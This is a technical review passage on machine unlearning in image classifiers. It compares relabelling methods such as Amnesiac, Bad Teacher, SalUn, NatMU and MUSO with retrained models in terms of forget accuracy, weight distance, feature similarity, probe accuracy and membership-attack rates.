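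He and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. NatMU makes four blends from each forget image, fading part of the forget image into part of a retain image, and gives each blend the retain image's label. For comparison, they trained another model on the same partial forget images and labels, but with zeros in place of the retain content. They tracked how often each model assigned the new label to the partial forget image alone. The model trained without retain content quickly learned to do so, but the NatMU model's rate stayed low throughout training, presumably because it could get the label right from the retain part of each blend.

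These curves are slightly unfair to the model without retain content, because it was tested on the same pictures it trained on, while the other model never saw those pictures with parts blanked out. Forget accuracy on the complete original images is a better comparison, since neither model trained on them. It was 58.00% without retain content and 75.08% with it, compared with 75.32% for the retrained model. When He and colleagues also removed the masks, so that four copies of each complete forget image carried four wrong labels, forget accuracy fell to 1.16%.

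All of these labels were plausible, because NatMU takes them from the four wrong classes that the original model ranks highest for the forget image. A picture of a cat might get "dog" but is unlikely to get "lorry". Evidently, plausible wrong labels also cause severe over-forgetting if nothing in the picture supports them.

### Reusing settings from another deletion

A developer could tune a method once, on a trial deletion for which retraining is feasible, and reuse the settings afterwards. He et al. tested this by applying the best settings for deleting 10% of each dataset to deleting 1%. They also applied the settings tuned for one sub-class to another. The figures are forget accuracies in percent.

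| Settings tuned on | Applied to | Retrained | Amnesiac | Bad Teacher | SalUn | NatMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 1% | 92.80 | 87.54 | 88.09 | 85.60 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | CIFAR-100, 1% | 75.32 | 28.97 | 39.67 | 37.97 | 73.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 10% | TinyImageNet, 1% | 68.00 | 23.75 | 36.63 | 29.82 | 64.74 |
| CIFAR-20, rocket | CIFAR-20, sea | 80.08 | 70.16 | 83.80 | 69.28 | 74.36 |

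In the 10%-to-1% test, Amnesiac ended an average of 32 points below the retrained model across the three datasets, SalUn 28 and Bad Teacher 24. Most of the shortfall came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, since the gaps on CIFAR-10 were only 5 to 7 points. The average gap of 2.03 points reported for NatMU is actually the average change from its own tuned accuracy. Its average gap to the retrained model is 1.98 points.

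The overshoot probably happens because 5,000 wrong labels are harder to fit in five epochs than 500, so a 10% deletion needs more aggressive settings to reach the retrained model's forget accuracy. The longer runs on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. After 20 epochs, Amnesiac's forget accuracy was 0.07% with the settings for a 10% deletion and 11.04% with the settings for 1%.

NatMU's advantage is smaller in the sub-class test. With the rocket settings, NatMU finished 5.72 points below the retrained model on sea images, and Bad Teacher finished 3.72 points above it. No relabelling method in that test was more than 11 points away from the retrained model, so reusing settings does not always fail badly.

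### Stopping early without a retrained model

The obvious remedy is to stop when forget accuracy reaches the retrained model's, but in practice a developer has to estimate that number.

For random subsets, test accuracy is a good estimate of the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted images. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses this kind of estimate in SCRUB+R, a procedure for an unlearning method that deliberately raises the error on the forget set. The developer first assembles held-out examples with the same distribution as the forget set, so if the forget set contains only one class, the held-out set does too. The developer then trains to the end, saving a copy of the model after every epoch, and measures the final model's error on the held-out examples. Finally, the developer goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

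SCRUB+R is based on the assumption that a model can get held-out examples right only by generalising from its training data, which by the end of unlearning should mean the retain set. With relabelling, this assumption often fails. On the sea images, Amnesiac's final model got only 23.60% of the held-out images right, because the wrong labels had damaged its predictions for unseen seascapes too. SCRUB+R would then go back to the copy with a forget accuracy near 24%, whereas the retrained model's is 80.08%. Measuring held-out accuracy on the original model instead would avoid the damage but bring back the influence of the deleted data. That would be a serious error for rockets, since the retrained model recognises only 1.60% of held-out rockets and the original model, having trained on rockets, presumably recognises most of them.

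With 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, by contrast, Amnesiac's final test accuracy of 76.08% would have been almost the right reference. Early stopping without a retrained model is therefore feasible for small random deletions, at least when judged by accuracy. It becomes unreliable when the forget set consists of a distinct kind of example, and a developer may also have no held-out examples of that kind.

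A correct reference is useful only if some saved copy comes close to it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports accuracies over 10,240 models after SCRUB had removed 200 images of one CIFAR-10 class, but only after filtering out failed runs. To count as a success, a run needed high retain accuracy and a forget accuracy that was below it and similar to the accuracy on held-out images. Forget error can also change abruptly. In speech-recognition experiments with a different unlearning method, *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) stops training once the word error rate on the forget set reaches 75%. The error rate usually stays fairly stable for the first epochs and then jumps, often rising from 60% to 80% within a single epoch. The paper presents this as reassuring because nearby thresholds select nearly the same model. But if a retrained model's error falls inside the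 jump, a developer trying to match it would have to save copies more often than once an epoch.

Another kind of rule uses gradients. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) stops unlearning when the dot product of the retain gradient $g_r$ and the forget gradient $g_f$ exceeds

$$\sqrt{(\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|)^2 - \frac{Q^2}{R^2}\|g_r\|^2}$$

Rearranged, the condition is that the part of $g_f$ perpendicular to $g_r$ has become shorter than $Q/R$. Roughly, training ends when it can no longer change the network's outputs on the forget examples enough without also affecting the retain loss. Checking this doesn't require a retrained model, but the stopping point also doesn't depend on the retrained model's accuracy. If a relabelled network can memorise wrong labels with almost no effect on the retain loss, its accuracy on the forget examples could fall below the retrained model's well before the condition is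 met.

### SalUn's weight mask

By default, SalUn trains only the half of the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set. To find them, Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of that loss, with the correct labels, once, at the original model's weights $\theta_o$. The mask is

$$m = \mathbf{1}\big(|\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta; D_f)|_{\theta=\theta_o} \ge \gamma\big)$$

with the threshold $\gamma$ normally at the median. Each update then becomes $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the random-label loss and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

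With plain gradient descent, a small step on all the weights lowers the loss by about $\eta\sum_i g_i^2$. With the mask, the sum includes only the unfrozen weights, so at the same learning rate the loss falls more slowly, or at best equally fast. But the mask doesn't change the loss function, so the model is still trained to give each forget image its wrong label. Half of a ResNet18 is more than five million weights, which is plenty to memorise 500 labels. After 20 epochs with 1% of the training data deleted, SalUn's forget accuracy was 25.36% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.04% for Amnesiac, but it was 0.36% on CIFAR-100.

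Fan and colleagues' results only partly support the description of the mask as a brake. With 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, the retrained model misclassified 5.24% of the forget set, random labels without the mask 7.61%, and SalUn 2.85%. The unmasked version therefore over-forgot by 2.37 points and SalUn under-forgot by 2.39, so SalUn's better average gap came almost entirely from the membership metric. With 50% deleted, SalUn forgot more than the unmasked version, misclassifying 7.75% against 4.80%. This was close to the retrained model's 7.91%, but SalUn's retain accuracy fell to 94.28%. The researchers searched for each method's learning rate separately, so these comparisons mix the effect of the mask with that of the learning rate.

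Habbati and colleagues removed that confound for full-class deletion. They ran random-label unlearning from the same ResNet18 with SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, and no mask, keeping the loss, learning rate and number of epochs fixed. On CIFAR-10, all three versions ended at 0% forget accuracy and mostly assigned each deleted class to the same wrong class. Since the retrained model also scores 0% here, the test provides little evidence about overshoot, but it suggests that the choice of weights to update hardly affects where training ends.

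Habbati and colleagues also conclude that the mask is not very specific to the data it is meant to remove. On CIFAR-10, they divided the number of weights that two masks share by the number that appear in either. This overlap was 0.397 between masks for two different deleted classes, and 0.395 between a mask for a deleted class and one computed from the retain set. Two random masks of this size would overlap by about 0.333. Such low overlaps could also mean that each class has its own set of weights, so the equal performance of the random mask is the stronger evidence.

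The proportion of weights to unfreeze is another setting to tune. Fan and colleagues found that updating too many weights causes over-forgetting, updating too few causes under-forgetting, and the best proportion falls as the forget set grows. They chose the proportion with a grid search in steps of 10%, comparing each result with the retrained model.

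## How relabelling moves weights and features away from retraining

Wrong labels also affect a model's final weights. For a linear model, *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact difference between the unlearned and retrained weights, and uses it to work out which labels would remove that difference.

### Training finds the nearest solution

The analysis uses a random-feature model. A fixed layer with random weights turns each image $x$ into a vector $z(x)$ of $D$ numbers, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ that combine these numbers into an output, $w^\top z(x)$. When $D$ is larger than the number of training examples, many choices of $w$ fit every label exactly.

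Which of these training finds depends on where it starts. With the squared loss, the gradient on an example is a multiple of its feature vector, so gradient descent can only move the weights along the feature vectors of the training examples. As a result, it ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point $w_0$. If the columns of $Z$ are the feature vectors and $y$ holds the labels, that solution is

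$$w = w_0 + Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}(y - Z^\top w_0)$$

The last factor is the model's error at the start, and the rest gives the smallest movement that removes it.

Yang and colleagues apply this formula to three models. The original model $w_o$ starts at $w_0$ and fits all the data. The retrained model $w_*$ starts at $w_0$ and fits only the retain set. The unlearned model $w_u$ starts at $w_o$ and fits the retain examples with their true labels and the forget examples with new labels $\tilde{y}_f$.

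### The difference in weights

Let $Z_r$ and $Z_f$ hold the features of the retain and forget examples. The matrix $\Pi_r = Z_r(Z_r^\top Z_r)^{-1}Z_r^\top$ projects any vector onto the space that the retain features span. The original model already fits the retain labels, so the formula for the retrained weights simplifies to

$$w_* = w_0 + \Pi_r(w_o - w_0)$$

Retraining keeps the part of the original training's movement that lies along the retain features and drops the rest. Theorem 4 in *MUSO* then gives the difference between the retrained and unlearned weights. In the notation used here, it is

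$$w_* - w_u = (I-\Pi_r)\,Z_f\,M\,\big(Z_f^\top w_* - \tilde{y}_f\big), \qquad M = \big(Z_f^\top (I-\Pi_r) Z_f\big)^{-1}$$

The factor $(I-\Pi_r)Z_f$ is the part of the forget features that no combination of retain features can reproduce. Moving the weights in these directions changes the outputs on forget examples but not on retain examples. The model fits the retain set before unlearning and must still fit it afterwards, so the net change in its weights must lie in these directions.

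The matrix $M$ converts a required change in output into a change in weights. It is large when a forget example is almost a combination of other examples, because the weights then have to move a long way to change that example's output.

The bracket is the target mismatch, here the retrained model's outputs minus the imposed labels. Corollary 5 follows at once, because setting

$$\tilde{y}_f = Z_f^\top w_* = Z_f^\top\big(w_0 + \Pi_r(w_o - w_0)\big)$$

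makes the bracket zero and the two sets of weights identical. Yang and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, but it is also necessary. Multiplying both sides of the theorem by $Z_f^\top$ cancels everything in front of the bracket, so any other labels leave a difference. For this model, then, He and colleagues' remark that the ideal label is the retrained model's prediction is a theorem.

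The right-hand side of the corollary contains only the data, the starting weights and the original weights, so a developer can compute the ideal labels without retraining. In the linear case, relabelling is unnecessary because the same quantities give $w_*$ directly. The labels become useful in deep networks, for which Yang and colleagues built an algorithm that approximates them during training.

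The theorem depends on the squared loss, on fixed features, and on training until the model fits every label. The argument fails with cross-entropy because, when a model can fit the data perfectly, no finite weights minimise this loss, and the weights keep growing during training.

### A two-weight example

In a small example, a model has two weights that both start at zero. The retain example has features (1, 0), the forget example has features (0.6, 0.8), and both have the label +1. Fitting both requires $w_1 = 1$ and $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 = 1$, so the original weights are (1, 0.5). Training on the retain example alone leaves the second weight at zero, so the retrained weights are (1, 0). The retrained model's output on the forget example is 0.6, which has the correct sign even though the model never trained on that example, because both examples have a positive first feature.

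If the developer relabels the forget example as −1 and trains the original model on both examples, the first weight must end at 1 again and the second must satisfy $0.6 + 0.8w_2 = -1$, which gives (1, −2). The original weights were 0.5 away from the retrained ones, and the new weights are 2 away on the other side, four times as far. Redrawing the label at random from +1 and −1 gives an average label of 0, which leads to (1, −0.75), also further from the retrained weights than the original. Only the label 0.6 leads to the retrained weights, (1, 0). All four weight vectors fit the retain example perfectly, so the retain loss is the same for all of them.

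The damage depends on how much the forget example resembles the retain example. The table gives the distance to the retrained weights for three forget examples, each with a feature vector of length 1.

| Features of the forget example | Retrained output | Original model | After label 0 | After label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.14 | 3.43 | 7 |

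If the forget example has nothing in common with the retain example, the label 0 exactly matches retraining. If it is nearly a duplicate, the original model is already close to the retrained one, and the label −1 takes the weights 49 times as far from the retrained weights as they were originally. A randomly deleted photograph of a bicycle, with hundreds of other bicycles still in the training set, is closer to the near-duplicate case in the last row, while the deleted rockets are closer to the first row.

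Stopping early helps only partly. Suppose gradient descent takes small steps and weights both examples equally. For the forget example (0.6, 0.8) with the label −1, the output falls to the retrained model's 0.6 when the weights are about (0.78, 0.17). These weights are 0.28 from the retrained weights, closer than the original 0.5. But the output on the retain example has dropped from 1 to 0.78, because each step towards the wrong label also lowers the weight that the two examples share. Further training raises the retain output back towards 1 but pushes the forget output below 0.6.

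The linear analysis also covers methods that blend forget examples with retain examples, as NatMU does. Suppose the blend $(1-c)z_r + cz_f$ is given the retain example's label $y_r$. The model must also give $y_r$ on the retain example, so it can fit the blend only by giving $y_r on the forget example too. An appendix to *MUSO* proves in general that a linear model's final weights depend on the label and not on $c$, so blending is equivalent to relabelling in such a model. NatMU blends pixels, and a deep network's features are not linear in the pixels, so the proof is consistent with NatMU's better results, but it suggests that any advantage of blending comes from the network's nonlinearity.

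### The test on MNIST

Yang and colleagues tested the theorem on 600 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7, with 5,000 random features. They deleted one whole digit, 200 images of the digit 7, or 200 random images, and repeated each experiment five times. The distance in the table is the squared distance to the retrained weights divided by the number of features. Accuracies are in percent. "Random labels" is their version of Amnesiac.

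| Deleted | Forget accuracy: retrained / random labels | Test accuracy: retrained / random labels | Distance: original / random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 5.33 / 6.53 | 50.77 / 56.00 | 0.1027 / 0.1037 |
| 200 sevens | 87.60 / 88.20 | 92.10 / 84.63 | 0.0554 / 0.0566 |
| 200 random images | 93.90 / 94.20 | 92.63 / 84.75 | 0.0485 / 0.0501 |

With the labels from Corollary 5, the distance fell to 0.0002 or less in all three cases, which confirms the theorem. With random labels, forget accuracy nearly matched the retrained model's, but the weights ended slightly further from that model's than they started. Bad Teacher also increased the distance each time, to 0.1039, 0.0577 and 0.0506.

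These increases are small. The rise from 0.1027 to 0.1037 is about 1%, and the standard deviations over the five runs were 0.0029 and 0.0038, so it could easily be noise. All six comparisons show an increase, which is mild evidence of a real effect. Yang and colleagues interpret the increase as movement in the opposite direction to the retrained model, but a sideways step would also increase the distance. A safer conclusion is that relabelling changed the forget accuracy without bringing the weights closer to those of the retrained model.

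The effect is much weaker than in the two-weight example partly because the researchers stopped the random-label and Bad Teacher runs early, based on forget accuracy. They also left out runs where random labels led to unusually long training. Theorem 4 describes where training would end if it continued until the model fitted the wrong labels, and these runs stopped well before that point.

The loss of test accuracy is clearer than the change in distance. When 200 random images were deleted, the random-label model's forget accuracy was within 0.3 points of the retrained model's, but its test accuracy was 7.88 points lower. Its accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 100% to 96.80%. The two-weight model had the same problem when training stopped early.

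The whole-digit result also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to the weights. With only two digits, the wrong label is always the remaining digit, and the retrained model assigns about 95% of the deleted images to that digit anyway. The imposed labels therefore usually match the retrained model's predictions. But the theorem compares numerical outputs, which can be very different even when two models predict the same class.

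### Why matching outputs is not enough

The distance between two deep networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave, because networks trained on the same data from different random starts can behave alike with very different weights. Researchers compare representations instead. A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an image and that its final layer, the prediction head, turns into logits.

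Two models can have identical outputs and different representations. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) construct an example in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They add a fixed vector, which the prediction head maps to zero, to a retrained model's representation of every forget image. The logits don't change, but a new head could use the added vector to pick out the forget images.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that such hidden differences come out as soon as someone trains the model further. Suppose a retrained and an unlearned model agree on a set of inputs, and each takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on example $i$, updating only its head. Let $F^+_{*,i}$ and $F^+_{u,i}$ be their outputs on the whole set afterwards, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs on example $i$, which is the same for both models.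 Then

$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert F^+_{*,i} - F^+_{u,i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2} = \lVert \Phi_*\Phi_*^\top - \Phi_u\Phi_u^\top \rVert^2$$

where each row of $\Phi$ is the representation of one input. The matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of representations. The equation holds because a step on example $i$ changes the output on example $j$ in proportion to the dot product of their representations. If the two models disagree about which examples are alike, the same step will spread differently in each. This is a practical concern for any company that keeps updating its model after a deletion.

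### Features that retraining would have learned

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which the retrained model relies on a feature that the original model never had. In such a case, removing features from the original model is not enough to match retraining.

Every input in their model has two parts, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The first part is a shortcut, a number $s = cy$ that always reveals the label. The second is a pair of numbers whose signs either match or differ. In the retain set, matching signs mean +1 and differing signs mean −1, which is the classic XOR problem. In the forget set, which makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the rule is reversed. The pairs are scaled so that the two groups' XOR signals cancel exactly in the full data, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The network computes

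$$f(s,\tilde{z}) = as + \tfrac{1}{2}(u^\top \tilde{z})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v^\top \tilde{z})^2$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the pair and $a$, $u$ and $v$ are the trainable weights. The difference of the two squares can represent the XOR rule.

When the network trains on the full data, the XOR signals cancel, $u$ and $v$ stay equal, and it learns only the shortcut. The XOR rule becomes useful when the network is retrained on the retain set alone. As retraining continues, the XOR feature's strength, meaning its variance across the data, grows so much faster than the shortcut's that the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength, $\lambda_s/\lambda_-$, goes to zero.

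Random labels lead somewhere else. With labels drawn evenly from +1 and −1, training pushes the logit on each forget example towards zero. Starting from a network that uses only the shortcut, it does this by building up just enough of the XOR feature to cancel the shortcut on the forget examples. That balance fixes the ratio of the two strengths, and Theorem 4.2 gives its limit as

$$\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_-} \to \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

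The limit is 4.5 when 10% of the data is deleted and 49.5 when 1% is deleted, so the shortcut still dominates after a small deletion. Adding the retain examples with their true labels does not change the limit. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget examples without giving them new labels, eventually reaches the retrained model's ratio, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

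In this construction, the random-label network under-forgets rather than over-forgets, by the definitions used for outputs. The XOR rule is reversed for the forget examples, so the retrained network, which applies the rule to them, becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer. Random labels leave the true-class probability at one half, which is higher than the retrained network's. Random labels can evidently produce the wrong features whether the output error is over-forgetting or under-forgetting.

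### The test on a vision transformer

Dolgova and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. They took a version pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and deleted one class from each of the dataset's 20 broader groups, removing 20% of the training data in total.

To find the features, they trained 20 models of each kind and extracted the main directions of variation in each model's representations. Directions from different models that respond alike to the same images count as one feature. For each feature $t$ of the retrained models, they looked for the most similar direction in the unlearned models and assigned a penalty $d_t$ between 0, for a close match, and 1, for no match at all. With $\lambda_t$ as the feature's strength, the feature discrepancy is

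$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lambda_t^2 d_t^2}{\sum_t \lambda_t^2}}$$

They computed it on flower photographs from the Flowers-102 dataset. They also froze each model, trained a new linear head on its representations to classify the flowers, and measured the head's accuracy.

| Model | Feature discrepancy | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 |
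| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Random labelling had the lowest accuracy of the eight methods and the largest discrepancy. On the discrepancy measure, the original model, which had undergone no unlearning, was much closer to the retrained model than the random-label model was.

The wrong labels probably caused only part of this damage. Plain fine-tuning, which uses no wrong labels, lost 10.67 points, compared with 14.83 for random labels. Most of the loss may come from five epochs of fairly aggressive training on a network whose useful features came from a much larger dataset. Each method also had its own tuned learning rate, so even the 4.16-point difference may not be due to the labels alone.

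The random-label model also differed from the retrained model on ordinary metrics. Its forget accuracy was close, at 0.4% compared with 0%, but its retain accuracy was 6.7 points lower and its test accuracy 5.7 points lower, which would have given some warning to a developer who checked. Training a new head on the retain set raised retain accuracy to 99.0%, but test accuracy was still 4.2 points below the retrained model's, so the old head was not the only problem.

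Dolgova and colleagues also tried to repair SalUn's representations by adding the missing features from a retrained model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random vectors did not. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the retrained model was already good at classifying flowers, so some improvement was to be expected.

The pattern was similar in ResNet-56, a convolutional network, including when the researchers deleted only 4.64% of the images, chosen for their blue or green borders. But on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, most methods left the features close to the original model's. So how far unlearning moves the features depends on the dataset and the deletion request.

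### Deleted information that stays in the features

Other studies find that unlearned models still contain much of what they were supposed to forget. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* deleted 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes from a ResNet-50. It compared the models' representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well two models agree about which images are alike. Scores range from near zero, when the models have nothing in common, to 100%, when they agree completely. All nine unlearning methods produced models that were more similar to the original model than to the retrained one.

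One of the nine, pseudo-labelling, avoids random labels by relabelling each forget image with the class that the original model ranks highest among the remaining ones. It reduced forget accuracy to 1.0% and kept retain accuracy at 79.5%, but its representations stayed close to the original model's. Unlearning by changing only the final layer often gave nearly as good accuracy results. The researchers suggest that training mostly changes the final layer because that is enough to fit the new labels.

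Random labels gave a quite different result in the same test. On the Office-Home images, similarity to the retrained model was 6.3% for the random-label model and 9.7% for SalUn, compared with 89.8% for the original model. But both methods ran without any retain data here, and their retain accuracy fell to 14.3% and 19.7%, compared with 76.0% for the retrained model. These networks had lost most of their abilities, so their low similarity is weak evidence about relabelling with retain data.

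Yong and colleagues' test is fairer because their version of Amnesiac kept a retain accuracy of 97.87%. They deleted the aeroplane class from CIFAR-10 and compared the representations of the deleted images after unlearning with those from ten retrained ResNet18 models. They also trained a linear probe, a single new layer on top of the frozen network, to classify all ten classes using the original labels.

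| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained models, deleted images | Probe accuracy on deleted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 0.580 | 98.20 |
| Another retrained model | 0.00 | 0.800 | 45.14 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 0.087 | 74.68 |

Amnesiac moved the representations far from those of the retrained model, but the probe recognised many more aeroplanes than it did in the retrained model. Pairs of retrained models almost always had similarity scores between 0.777 and 0.836, so random variation between training runs does not explain Amnesiac's low similarity.

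The two results are compatible because CKA and the probe measure different things. CKA on the deleted images depends on how the aeroplanes relate to one another, which arbitrary labels can scramble. The probe can succeed as long as the aeroplanes as a group remain separate from the other classes. The network also changed mostly near its end. In the first three blocks, Amnesiac was still very similar to a retrained model, as the original model was. Much of what the network had learned about aeroplanes could therefore survive in the earlier layers.

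The two-weight example shows how outputs can overshoot while information remains. The second weight responds only to the forget example, so it holds everything the model has learned from that example in particular. It is 0.5 in the original model, 0 in the retrained model and −2 after relabelling, so the relabelled model holds more of this information than the original, with the sign reversed. Similarly, a deep network that gives aeroplanes an unusually low aeroplane probability must still be able to recognise them, and a probe can use that ability to label them correctly.

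A class can be hard to relearn even when a probe can still read information about it. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five deleted aeroplanes and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of unseen aeroplanes. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs, but Amnesiac did not in any of three runs. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set without relabelling anything, reached it in 25 to 35 epochs in all three runs. This suggests that wrong labels can make a class harder to relearn than if the network had never seen it, although there were only three Amnesiac runs and three of the retrained models also failed.

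These probe and similarity results come from deletions of whole classes. If the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model can still recognise every class, and unlearning should remove only the memory of particular images. A probe that recognises the deleted images' classes therefore cannot be used to tell whether unlearning worked. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* acknowledges that deleting single examples is unlikely to shift the representations enough for CKA to detect. For smaller deletions, the best evidence that relabelled networks retain information about specific images is still He and colleagues' sub-class test, in which Amnesiac did worse on deleted seascapes than on unseen ones.

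## How confidence collapses while accuracy still matches

With careful tuning, a relabelled model can match the retrained model's forget accuracy to within about one percentage point. Its probabilities for the same images can still be far from the retrained model's, because accuracy depends only on which class ranks first.

### Three ways the output can change

Relabelling can lower the probability of the true class, lower the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to, and move the remaining probability to classes that get very little from the retrained model. These changes often occur together, but a metric that detects one can miss the others.

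The table extends the earlier ten-class example, in which the retrained model assigns a deleted cat picture probabilities of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog". The last column is the entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when the ten classes share it equally.

| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Other eight classes | Highest | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
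| Retrained model | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0125 each | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Remainder spread evenly | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.028 each | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Low confidence | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 each | 0.28 | 2.17 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 for "lorry", 0.01 for each of the rest | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The first three predictions all count as correct, so forget accuracy does not distinguish them. The low-confidence row shows confidence collapse, in which the highest probability on forget examples falls far below the retrained model's. The last row has the lowest true-class probability in the table but the highest confidence, so a test based on confidence alone would not flag it as uncertain.

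Confidence can also collapse when the true-class probability has little room to fall. In the sub-class test by He and colleagues, the retrained model classified only 3.04% of the deleted rockets correctly, but the entropy-based membership attack still classed 21.68% of them as training members, so the model was evidently confident about many of its wrong answers. Amnesiac had almost the same accuracy on the deleted rockets, at 2.60%, but the attack classed none of them as members.

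### Membership rates at matched accuracy

He et al. tuned each method to bring its forget accuracy close to the retrained model's, then ran the membership attack. Each cell in the table gives forget accuracy followed by the percentage of forget images that the attack classified as members.

| Deleted | Retrained | Amnesiac | Bad Teacher | SalUn | NatMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 92.80 / 80.16 | 92.52 / 45.00 | 91.60 / 51.52 | 93.00 / 57.06 | 93.08 / 71.32 |
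| CIFAR-10, 10% | 93.64 / 80.59 | 93.56 / 36.37 | 93.44 / 32.64 | 93.15 / 40.13 | 93.88 / 73.80 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 75.32 / 55.24 | 75.68 / 7.32 | 74.20 / 2.36 | 74.60 / 22.02 | 75.08 / 41.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 74.76 / 55.05 | 74.59 / 4.01 | 74.42 / 0.10 | 75.14 / 17.38 | 74.50 / 38.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1% | 68.00 / 49.06 | 67.30 / 0.90 | 70.56 / 0.00 | 69.10 / 10.69 | 68.68 / 36.76 |
| TinyImageNet, 10% | 66.00 / 46.75 | 66.65 / 1.25 | 66.17 / 0.00 | 66.79 / 10.96 | 65.72 / 34.66 |

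With 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, the attack classed about 276 of the 500 forget images as members for the retrained model, 110 for SalUn, 37 for Amnesiac and 12 for Bad Teacher. The four models' forget accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other. The drop in member count relative to the retrained model is smaller on CIFAR-10, presumably because the retrained model gets only about 7% of those forget images wrong, so a method can match its accuracy with gentler training.

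These differences account for most of the average gap. With 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, Amnesiac's average gap was 16.10 points, and nearly all of it came from the membership rate. Plain fine-tuning had a smaller gap, 7.36 points, even though it clearly under-forgot.

The collapse was nearly total when Yang and colleagues deleted the sea images from CIFAR-20. Accuracy did not match as closely in this test.

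| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Classed as members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 82.40 | 59.08 |
| Amnesiac | 78.00 | 0.04 |
| Bad Teacher | 78.00 | 0.16 |
| SalUn | 79.20 | 0.00 |
| MUSO | 88.80 | 55.88 |

Amnesiac's 0.04% is one image across five runs of 500 images each. MUSO, which computes its labels from the data and the original weights, came close to the retrained model's membership rate but under-forgot by 6.40 points of accuracy. On a random 1% of CIFAR-100, its membership rate was much further from the retrained model's: the attack classed 19.72% of the forget images as members, compared with 55.44% for the retrained model.

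The NatMU and MUSO papers come from the same research group and use the same kind of attack, so they do not independently confirm each other. A separate group, Shi, Liu and colleagues, found a smaller drop in the same direction in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). When they deleted half of CIFAR-10, their random-label model had a forget accuracy of 89.52%, close to the retrained model's 89.02%, but their attack classed 61.15% of its forget images as members, compared with 82.79% for the retrained model.

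### Why matching accuracy lowers confidence

The original model classifies nearly all forget images correctly and with high confidence. Before it can misclassify one, the probability of another class has to rise to equal that of the true class. At that point neither class can have a probability above 0.5, so the entropy is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A ten-class prediction with 0.99 on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of only 0.08 nats.

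To match the retrained model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a method has to push about a quarter of the forget images past such a tie. Training on random labels also lowers the model's confidence on the other forget images, so many of those it still classifies correctly will have lost much of their confidence too. The retrained model gets a similar share wrong because those images look like other classes, and nothing lowers its confidence on the easy ones.

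With Bad Teacher, confidence can fall a long way before accuracy changes at all. Suppose training moves a prediction along a straight line from complete certainty about class $c$ towards a uniform distribution over $K$ classes:

$$p_c = 1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{K}, \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda}{K} \text{ for } j \ne c$$

The true class keeps the highest probability for any $\lambda$ below 1. With 100 classes and $\lambda = 0.9$, its probability is only 0.109, but every other class has 0.009. He et al. give a similar explanation for Bad Teacher's good forget accuracy on random subsets. The errors that occur must come from departures from this idealised path, such as a teacher whose outputs are not exactly uniform.

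He and colleagues also report that as they raise the learning rate from zero, forget accuracy and the membership rate both fall, but the membership rate falls faster. When it reaches the retrained model's level, forget accuracy is still well above the retrained model's. A developer can tune these methods to match one metric or the other, but usually not both. He and colleagues chose to match forget accuracy because they consider it more important for unlearning. If they had matched the membership rate instead, the same methods would have appeared to under-forget.

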